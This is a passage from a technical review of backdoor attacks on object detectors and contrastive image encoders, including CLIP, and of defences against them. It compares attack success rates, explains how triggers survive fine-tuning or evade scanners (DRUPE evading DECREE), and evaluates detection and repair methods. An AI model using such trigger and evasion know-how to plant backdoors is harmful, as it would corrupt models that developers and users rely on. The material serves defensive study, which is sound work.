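A developer can also download a complete detector and fine-tune it. Chan and colleagues tested whether this removes the backdoors from their four attacks. They took detectors trained on poisoned COCO photographs and fine-tuned them on clean VOC photographs, with a smaller initial learning rate. The target class was "person". The table gives ASR in percent, on COCO test images before fine-tuning and on VOC test images after it.

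| Attack | Faster R-CNN, before | Faster R-CNN, after | YOLOv3, before | YOLOv3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | 95.4 | 93.8 | 95.8 | 92.1 |
| Object disappearance | 80.0 | 63.0 | 57.4 | 50.9 |
| Regional misclassification | 62.8 | 18.1 | 59.4 | 17.6 |
| Global misclassification | 47.4 | 13.9 | 48.5 | 14.5 |

The generation attack kept almost all of its earlier attack success rate (ASR), and the disappearance attack kept 79% and 89% of its ASR on the two detectors, presumably because clean photographs, like the clean pairs used to repair CLIP, never contain the trigger. But both misclassification attacks lost about 70% of their ASR on both detectors.

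Chan and colleagues attribute the difference to what each attack depends on. For generation, the detector only has to retain the trigger's pattern. For disappearance, the trigger cancels the features of a person. Misclassification depends on the features of the other classes, which differ between the two data sets. VOC's "tv" class, for example, includes computer monitors and laptops, whereas COCO has a separate class for laptops. After fine-tuning, the trigger made the detector classify only 5% of televisions as people, compared with 38% of cars.

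The comparison between televisions and cars fits this explanation, but two classes out of nineteen are a small sample. Cars also fit it imperfectly, because they look much the same in both data sets, yet 38% is below the average for either misclassification attack on COCO, even though VOC has fewer tiny objects that a detector might miss.

The experiment also confounds the type of attack with the classes involved. The generation and disappearance attacks covered only people, a class that means the same in both data sets, while the misclassification attack covered all the other classes. If Chan and colleagues are right, a backdoor that hides televisions should also have faded, but they did not test one.

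Another possible cause is the change from 80 classes to 20. The detector's last layer needs different outputs, so developers usually replace it and train a new one, which would remove any part of the backdoor stored there. Generation could survive if the earlier layers gave the trigger the features of a person, because the new layer would learn from clean photographs to call those features "person". Disappearance could survive through the parts that score whether a box contains any object, which do not depend on the list of classes.

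Plain BadDet misclassification backdoors generally survived when Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned on a small number of clean images with the same classes, so misclassification backdoors are not inherently fragile. Either the new classes and photographs or the larger amount of clean data must have weakened them in the VOC test.

Chan and colleagues scored the detectors on triggered images against the true labels, and their own mAP figures show that the misclassification backdoors remained. The table shows how much of its clean mAP each detector lost on those images.

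| Attack | Faster R-CNN, before (%) | Faster R-CNN, after (%) | YOLOv3, before (%) | YOLOv3, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional misclassification | 85 | 42 | 82 | 42 |
| Global misclassification | 52 | 37 | 54 | 45 |

For global misclassification, fine-tuning removed about 70% of the ASR but much less of the damage to mAP. False "person" boxes cannot explain the remaining damage, because Faster R-CNN's mean AP for the other nineteen classes also fell, from 75.1 on clean images to 46.6 with the trigger in the corner. This happened even though the detector relabelled only 13.9% of objects as people. The trigger covered little besides the corner, so it cannot have hidden many objects. Other causes cannot be ruled out without a figure for a clean detector on the same triggered images.

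The trigger probably still disturbed the features of cars and televisions, but the fine-tuned detector no longer mapped the disturbed features to "person". This resembles the case of an encoder whose downstream task lacks the target class. The attacker can no longer choose the label, but the user still gets wrong answers.

### A backdoored encoder inside a detector

Many detectors start from a pre-trained encoder, called the backbone, and add the parts that propose and classify boxes. Someone who plants a backdoor in the encoder could therefore affect detectors built on it without altering any box annotations. The BadEncoder, DRUPE and INACTIVE experiments tested only classifiers, and Chan and colleagues started from a poisoned detector rather than a poisoned backbone.

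The main difference is that a classifier uses one vector for the whole image, while a detector must locate each object as well as classify it. A ResNet encoder produces that vector in its last step by averaging a grid of features, which has 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. A detector uses the grid itself, and usually finer grids from earlier layers as well. BadEncoder's losses depend only on the averaged vector.

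Training could add 1 to one number in the encoder's average by adding 1 to that number in all 49 cells, or by adding 49 in the single cell that contains the trigger. Both changes give the same loss and the same ASR in a classifier, but a detector would respond differently to each. The table shows what one would expect if the reference image were a truck.

| What the trigger changes | Detector has a "truck" class | Detector has no such class |
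|---|---|---|
| Cells around the trigger only | A false truck at the trigger, or an object under it relabelled | Objects under the trigger missed or mislabelled |
| Cells across the whole image | Many objects relabelled as trucks | Many objects missed or mislabelled |

The last column follows from the example with cats, dogs and horses, where a triggered animal got a top score of only 58%. A detector can count a region that resembles none of the classes as background, so a missing target class could turn an attack meant to relabel objects into one that hides them.

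How much of the backdoor reaches the finished detector would also depend on training. If the developer kept the backbone fixed, the trigger's effect on the grid would not change, and only the new parts could respond to it differently. For a developer who updated everything, the closest evidence is DRUPE's drop from 96.7% to 48.6%. That test differs from detector training, which uses labelled boxes and pushes the network to tell objects from background at every position.

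To settle this, researchers would need to plant the backdoor in the encoder alone, train one detector with a fixed backbone and another with a trainable one, and count relabelled, missing and invented objects separately, since a drop in mAP would not distinguish them. They would also need a clean backbone as a control and a target class that only some of the detectors include.

### Detectors that match boxes to text

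Open-vocabulary detectors take their classes from names or descriptions the user types in, rather than from a fixed list. A text encoder turns this text into vectors, and the detector compares each candidate region with them. This is zero-shot classification of each box, often with a model from the CLIP family.

Whether the target class is missing then depends on the class names the user types. Suppose a detector's image encoder moves the embeddings of triggered regions towards that of a truck, and a user searches for "cat", "dog" and "horse". A triggered dog may match none of these words well enough and go unreported. If the user adds "truck" to the list, the same detector, with unchanged weights, reports the dog as a truck. Testing such a detector on one list of classes would therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves on another.

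BadEncoder's zero-shot result on STL-10 shows that a triggered image can match the target's sentence even though the attacker changed only the image encoder. Tao and colleagues' attack, DRUPE, was also tested on CLIP for zero-shot classification, but it moved the embeddings of triggered images towards the embedding of the target's sentence instead of a photograph's. In this setting, DRUPE's attack success rate was 91.4%, compared with 99.5% for BadEncoder. Both results concern whole images containing one main object.

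Whether a pre-trained encoder's backdoor carries over to a detector depends on how the detector computes a vector for each region. One design crops every candidate region and runs CLIP's image encoder on the crop. Each crop is an ordinary image, so a trigger on the object would act as it does in a classifier if it survives cropping and resizing. A trigger outside the crop would have no effect on how that object is classified.

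Another design trains a separate detector to reproduce CLIP's vectors for many regions, which may block the backdoor. BadEncoder's L₂ loss makes the backdoored encoder agree with the clean one on images without the trigger, so a detector trained only on such images would copy almost normal behaviour. The backdoor would reach the detector only if its training images contained the trigger or if it started from the backdoored weights. An attacker could make the trigger more likely to appear in those images by using an everyday object.

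A detector could also inherit a backdoor through its text input if it used tuned prompts from an outside supplier. Bai and colleagues attacked CLIP through its prompts and left both of its encoders unchanged.

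## How contrastive backdoors are learned, and which defences that defeats

Many classifier defences find poisoned training data by looking for examples whose loss falls quickly or whose vectors form a separate cluster. Contrastive training mostly removed these signs in a controlled comparison that Li and colleagues published in December 2023.

### The same triggers under two kinds of training

In these experiments, 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 were poisoned. Some networks were then trained as ordinary classifiers and others as encoders with SimCLR, BYOL or MoCo. Two triggers were tested with both kinds of training: a random patch of 5 by 5 pixels and the faint frequency pattern from CTRL. Both appeared only on images of the target class, so every label stayed correct. A third trigger, which a second network generated for each image, was tested only on classifiers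 and with false labels, because its clean-label version worked poorly. The classifiers trained for 20 epochs and the encoders for 500, which gave them similar accuracy on clean images.

In each data set, 1% is about 500 images. That is a tenth of the target class in CIFAR-10, but the whole target class in CIFAR-100 and in ImageNet-100 as the paper describes it. An attacker who adds pictures to a public collection could not realistically alter a whole class, so CIFAR-10 is the fairer test. Nearly all the defence experiments used it.

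In the classifiers, the loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean ones, sometimes to zero within a few rounds. A fixed pattern is easier to learn than the varied appearance of a class such as birds. In the encoders, both losses fell gradually and at about the same pace. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, the poisoned images had a slightly lower loss, as expected if a trigger in both views makes them easier to match, but the gap was too small to separate them from the clean images. The results were similar with the patch and with three other network architectures.

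The difference comes from the training method rather than the images. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored SimCLR encoder with labels, on 50 clean images per class and 50 poisoned ones. The loss on the poisoned images again fell much faster.

### Entanglement

The second sign is a separate cluster of poisoned vectors. To measure how far it disappears, Li and colleagues defined an entanglement ratio. They pooled 800 images from each class with 800 poisoned images, which they treated as an extra class. They then took 1,000 other clean images of the target class and found the nearest neighbours of each in the pool:

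ER(c) = average share of a clean target image's k nearest neighbours that belong to class c

If the target is "bird" and k is 10, a clean bird whose neighbours are four clean birds, three poisoned birds and three other animals contributes 0.4 to the ratio for birds and 0.3 to the ratio for poisoned images. With eleven groups (CIFAR-10's ten clean classes and the poisoned images), neighbours drawn at random would give each group about 0.09.

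In the classifiers, the ratio for poisoned images was about the same as for any unrelated class, even though the networks gave poisoned images and clean bird images the same label. A classifier's last layer can assign one label to two distant regions, so its loss doesn't force the two groups together. In the encoders, the ratio for poisoned images was much higher than for unrelated classes, and for MoCo on CIFAR-100 it was about 31%, the same as for the target class.

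The contrast with the classifiers is more informative than the absolute ratio. If the poisoned images in the pool were target-class pictures, as in the training data, even an encoder that ignored the trigger would place them among the clean birds.

Both the backdoor and ordinary recognition also became stronger deeper in the network. Li and colleagues cut off a SimCLR encoder at four successively later points and trained a classifier on each shortened version. Clean accuracy rose from 64.5% to 72.1%, 79.3% and 83.1%, while ASR rose from 15.2% to 54.2%, 82.3% and 86.4%.

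### Why a stronger trigger can be a worse one

Li and colleagues then varied the strength of the frequency pattern. As it grew stronger, ASR in the classifiers climbed quickly to about 100% and stayed there, and clean accuracy hardly changed. In the encoders, ASR rose to about 100% and then dropped sharply, and the entanglement ratio rose and fell in the same way.

The patch showed the same curve. The table gives ASR in percent on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide.

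| Patch width (pixels) | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 57.0 | 34.6 | 45.6 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 65.6 | 64.3 |
| 15 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 18.1 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A single pixel scored roughly 10%, as an ineffective trigger would. The largest patches scored well below 10%, probably because they moved even real target-class images to another class, as the badly chosen truck photograph did in BadEncoder. The exact figures are noisy, since the appendix gives 33.2% instead of 57.0% for SimCLR with what appears to be the same 5-pixel patch.

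This is because an encoder has to learn the object and the trigger from the same image. The object's features keep poisoned birds close to clean birds, and the trigger's features tie the poisoned images to one another and, later, to any image with the trigger. If the trigger is too weak, the encoder still groups a horse image with the trigger among other horses. If the trigger is too strong, its features outweigh the bird's, and the poisoned images group together away from the target class. In a classifier, the label connects the trigger to the class, so a stronger trigger doesn't weaken the attack.

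To check this, Li and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the vectors of clean images and those of their poisoned copies, which measures how much can be inferred about one from the other. In the classifiers it quickly dropped to its minimum, so the vector of a poisoned bird kept almost no information about the bird. In the encoders it fell gradually, and ASR peaked while the vector still held some of that information.

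The approximation behind CTRL predicts the same curve because it weights the part of the loss that links the trigger to the target class by w(1 − w), where w is the trigger's share of the vector. This weight rises from 0.09 at w = 0.1 to 0.25 at w = 0.5, then falls back to 0.09 at w = 0.9.

### Classifier defences on both kinds of model

Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates the training images whose loss drops fastest and then trains the model to unlearn them. SCAn looks for a class whose vectors resemble a mixture of two groups. The table also includes Neural Cleanse, which searches the finished classifier for a small trigger, and STRIP, which checks whether a prediction stays the same when the input is blended with other images.

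| Defence and measure | Patch, classifier | Patch, encoder | Frequency pattern, classifier | Frequency pattern, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning: poisons found when isolating 1% of the data (%) | 93.6 | 0.8 | 92.8 | 2.4 |
| SCAn: poisons found at 2% false alarms (%) | 85.5 | 76.7 | 68.0 | 28.0 |
| STRIP: poisons found at 2% false alarms (%) | 5.9 | 1.5 | Not reported | 2.0 |
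| Neural Cleanse: anomaly index (above 2 counts as a backdoor) | 4.57 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 0.72 |

Anti-Backdoor Learning gives the clearest evidence that the training method matters, because its performance collapsed on the encoders with both triggers. The loss still helped somewhat to identify poisoned images. Isolating 20% of the data caught 63.6% of the frequency poisons, compared with 20% for a random choice. But that would discard about a fifth of the clean images and leave some 180 poisoned ones in place.

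For the other three defences, the trigger or the labels explain part of the failure:

- Neural Cleanse missed the frequency pattern in the classifier too, with an index of 1.47, although Li and colleagues describe it as successful against supervised attacks. It searches for a small patch, and this trigger covers the whole image. The fair comparison is the patch, where the index fell from 4.57 to 1.09.
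- SCAn did much worse on the encoder with the frequency pattern, but with the patch it was only nine points behind at 2% false alarms. At 0.5% the gap was wider, 28.4% against 51.5%.
- STRIP found almost nothing in the clean-label classifier either. With false labels, it found 59.8% of the patched images at 2% false alarms, so the labels mattered far more to it than the training method.

Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and flags the class where the split fits best. It needs labels, which Li and colleagues supplied for the test. On a SimCLR encoder backdoored with the frequency pattern, the target class scored lower than some clean classes, so the method did not flag it.

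In a test of fine-pruning, removing about 240 of the least active neurons from one layer of the classifier cut ASR to zero with a tolerable loss of accuracy. In the encoder, ASR and accuracy fell together, and only removing almost every neuron stopped the attack. The test used only the frequency pattern.

Changing the downstream task did not stop the attack either. A SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-100, with a classifier for CIFAR-10, was 53.3% accurate on clean images and 18.1% on triggered ones. Most triggered images received the same wrong label, as expected when the downstream task lacks the target class.

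### Poisoned images can blend in and still be conspicuous

Poisoned images can still be found despite entanglement. Li and colleagues also measured how close images in the same group lie to one another, on a scale where 0 is the tightest. Triggered images scored 0.0, and no clean class scored below 0.56. Poisoned bird images can lie among clean bird images, which gives a high entanglement ratio, and still be packed much more densely than the clean images around them.

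They used this to filter the training data of a SimCLR encoder on CIFAR-10. A fast clustering method found 96.6% of the poisoned images but also removed 10.2% of the clean ones. After retraining, the attack success rate (ASR) was 13.3% and clean accuracy was 80.1%. With a stricter setting, the method removed only 0.4% of the clean images but missed about 100 poisoned ones, which were enough for an ASR of 43.8%. A slower method found 99.6% of the poisoned images without removing any clean ones, but took an hour and a half instead of ten seconds.

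Pruning the channels that could most amplify a small change in their input also worked better than fine-pruning. The method needs no data, because it identifies these channels from the weights alone. It cut ASR to 14.3% and left accuracy at 80.4%. The range of settings that worked was much narrower than for a classifier, so good settings are harder to choose.

*DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) disagrees with the entanglement finding for CTRL. In its plots, CTRL's triggered images lie outside the region of clean images, so any clustering algorithm would find them. The plots show test-time images, which can come from any class, so they may not contradict the entanglement finding, which was measured on poisoned images of birds.

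### DECREE: searching an encoder for a trigger

Neural Cleanse tries every class in turn, but an encoder has no classes to try. DECREE, the scanner by Feng and colleagues, searches instead for the smallest patch that makes all images look alike to the encoder:

minimise Σ m, subject to an average similarity of at least β between the vectors of the patched images

Here m is the mask of the patch and β is a threshold close to 1. A real trigger raised the similarity of random images only from 0.22 to 0.29 on a clean encoder, compared with 0.99 on a backdoored one. A small patch that makes the vectors nearly identical therefore suggests a backdoor.

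DECREE needs the encoder and some unlabelled images, but no downstream task. Feng and colleagues tested it on 444 encoders and report high accuracy even without the original training data. They also considered training a second model to recognise backdoored encoders, but that would need 2,048 backdoored encoders at 48 hours each, or about 11 years of computing, plus more time for the clean ones.

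The method assumes that the trigger is a patch and that the encoder maps triggered images to tightly clustered vectors. Hou and colleagues found that it flagged encoders with BadEncoder or false-caption backdoors but missed DRUPE, which spreads the vectors out. They consider it inapplicable to CTRL and to the BadCLIP attack of Liang and colleagues, whose triggers it cannot reconstruct.

### Training a clean copy

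A defender who suspects an encoder could try to copy only its good behaviour. In *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2024) train an encoder with random starting weights to imitate the suspect one on clean images. Their method, MIMIC, needs the suspect encoder's weights and 2,000 clean images, 4% of CIFAR-10.

The backdoor transferred to the copy even though the clean training images did not contain the trigger. ASR was still 69% when the copy learned only to reproduce the encoder's vectors and to match views of the same image. A detector trained to reproduce CLIP's vectors on clean images may therefore also acquire CLIP's backdoor.

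MIMIC therefore adds a loss that makes the copy respond to the same parts of the image as the original in each layer. It gives more weight to layers that share more mutual information with the final vector. Han and colleagues prove that this information grows towards the last layer, but that is true of any network in which each layer feeds the next, backdoored or not. Better support comes from their measurements on poisoned images, where the shared information stayed negligible in every layer.

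The table gives averages over six combinations of pre-training data and downstream task.

| Defence | BadEncoder, ASR (%) | BadEncoder, accuracy (%) | SSL-Backdoor, ASR (%) | SSL-Backdoor, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7 | 76.3 | 50.7 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 17.5 | 68.2 | 16.9 | 70.4 |
| Fine-pruning | 21.0 | 69.6 | 20.5 | 70.4 |
| MEDIC, an older copying method | 14.0 | 65.8 | 10.6 | 66.3 |
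| MIMIC | 8.1 | 76.8 | 9.8 | 74.5 |

MIMIC's main advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is accuracy, because fine-tuning already removed most of the backdoor. Fine-pruning also did far better here than in the test by Li and colleagues, which used a different trigger and pruned a single layer. Han and colleagues tested only a white square on a small network, so their results provide little evidence about invisible triggers or DRUPE.

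### Rebuilding the image from its vector

DeDe checks individual images at test time. Hou and colleagues train a decoder that receives the encoder's vector and a few visible fragments of the image, and has to rebuild the whole image. If a triggered cat has the vector of an airplane, the fragments show a cat while the vector describes an airplane, and the result resembles neither. The score is the error

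‖x − decoder(f(x), visible fragments of x)‖²

The decoder receives only 10% of the image during training and usually 1% during testing, so that in testing it has to depend on the encoder's output vector. The defender needs only the encoder's outputs and unlabelled images, which can come from another data set or include a few poisoned images.

In Hou and colleagues' tests, DeDe's ROC-AUC was between 0.91 and 1.0 for five attacks. The reported detection and false alarm rates add up to almost 100% in nearly every case, such as 93.1% and 6.9% for BadEncoder. This suggests that they chose the threshold at which the miss rate equals the false alarm rate. A defender without triggered images could not find that threshold.

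*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) replaces the small decoder with a large pre-trained image generator, SDXL. It adapts SDXL to draw a picture from the suspect encoder's vector, then compares this picture with the original using a trusted encoder, DINOv2. Comparing meaning works better than comparing pixels, because the vector does not record where everything in the image was. For the false-caption attack on CLIP, the ROC-AUC was 0.74 with pixel distances and 0.997 with DINOv2.

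Chen and colleagues also re-tested DeDe and the density-based detector of Huang and colleagues. They scored both by the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing gives about 0.5 if half of the images contain a trigger.

| Attack | DeDe, original ROC-AUC | DeDe, re-test | Density detector | DEFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | Not tested | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| CTRL | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
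| BLTO | Not tested | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| False captions | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| BadEncoder | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| DRUPE | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| BadCLIP (Liang and colleagues) | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

Chen and colleagues attribute DeDe's lower scores in their tests to image size, saying that the original tests used images 64 pixels wide while they used images 224 pixels wide. That cannot be the whole reason, because Hou and colleagues describe using 224-pixel images for CLIP, where DeDe scored 1.00 and 0.93.

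The density detector succeeded only against false captions, which limits what one can conclude from the density filter's results on CIFAR-10. Such a method is at a disadvantage when the test set is full of triggered images, because they are no longer outliers. But the detector also failed on the other attacks when only 1% of the images were poisoned.

DEFUSE can also repair an image by partly regenerating it. For false captions, this cut ASR from 95.2% to 8.0%, but the model then classified only 22% of the triggered images correctly.

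### Comparing the suspect encoder with trusted ones

Large encoders trained by different teams tend to agree about which images are similar. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) treat disagreement as a sign of tampering. They train a network on clean images to score how well the suspect encoder's vector for an image fits the vectors from two trusted encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2. The network learns to tell matching sets of vectors from sets in which the suspect encoder's vector comes from a different image. A second version repairs the suspect vector instead, by learning to remove random noise from it with the trusted vectors as a guide.

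The method needs no access to the suspect encoder's weights. On an encoder trained on ImageNet with seven backdoors, the repair cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.2% to 3.4% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66.5%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. On CLIP, average ASR fell to zero.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the score separates matching from mismatched vectors, but their theorem covers only a mismatched vector drawn at random from another image. It does not guarantee that the method catches a trigger, because a trigger always moves images to a place that the attacker chose.

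Much of the repaired vector's content may come from the trusted encoders. In a test with four of them, corrupting SigLIP2 alone raised ASR to 25.7% and cut accuracy on triggered images from 62.5% to 32.4%. Corrupting any one of the other three left ASR at zero, and corrupting all four raised it to 100%. An attacker who poisons images on the public web might corrupt several encoders at once, because their developers all collect data there.

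### Are encoders still hard to defend?

It is still true, as claimed in 2023, that defences that search for fast-falling losses work poorly on contrastive encoders, as do some that search for separate clusters. Newer defences do work, but they rely on other resources. MIMIC uses clean images and the encoder's weights, while DEFUSE and the Platonic Defense use trusted encoders. A developer who already trusts DINOv2 could often build on it directly, so these defences are most useful to somebody who has to keep a particular encoder, for example because a larger system depends on it.

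The scores also overstate how well these detectors would work when most images are clean. Against SSL-Backdoor, DEFUSE found 85.2% of the triggered images with 81.0% precision. If half of the test images were triggered, it wrongly flagged about 20% of the clean ones. At the same rates, a set of 10,000 images with 100 triggered ones would produce 85 correct alarms and about 1,980 false ones. When Chen and colleagues lowered the share of poisoned images to 1% and let each defence discard at most a tenth of the data, DEFUSE reliably stopped only the false-caption attack. Adding a classifier trained with 10,000 clean images raised its recall considerably, but the defence then needs clean data again.

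The two 2026 defences, DEFUSE and the Platonic Defense, have the same first author, who also led the work on the Noisy Alignment attack. Neither paper compares its method with the other's. DeDe's scores fell sharply when another group tested it, so the results for these two defences also need independent testing.
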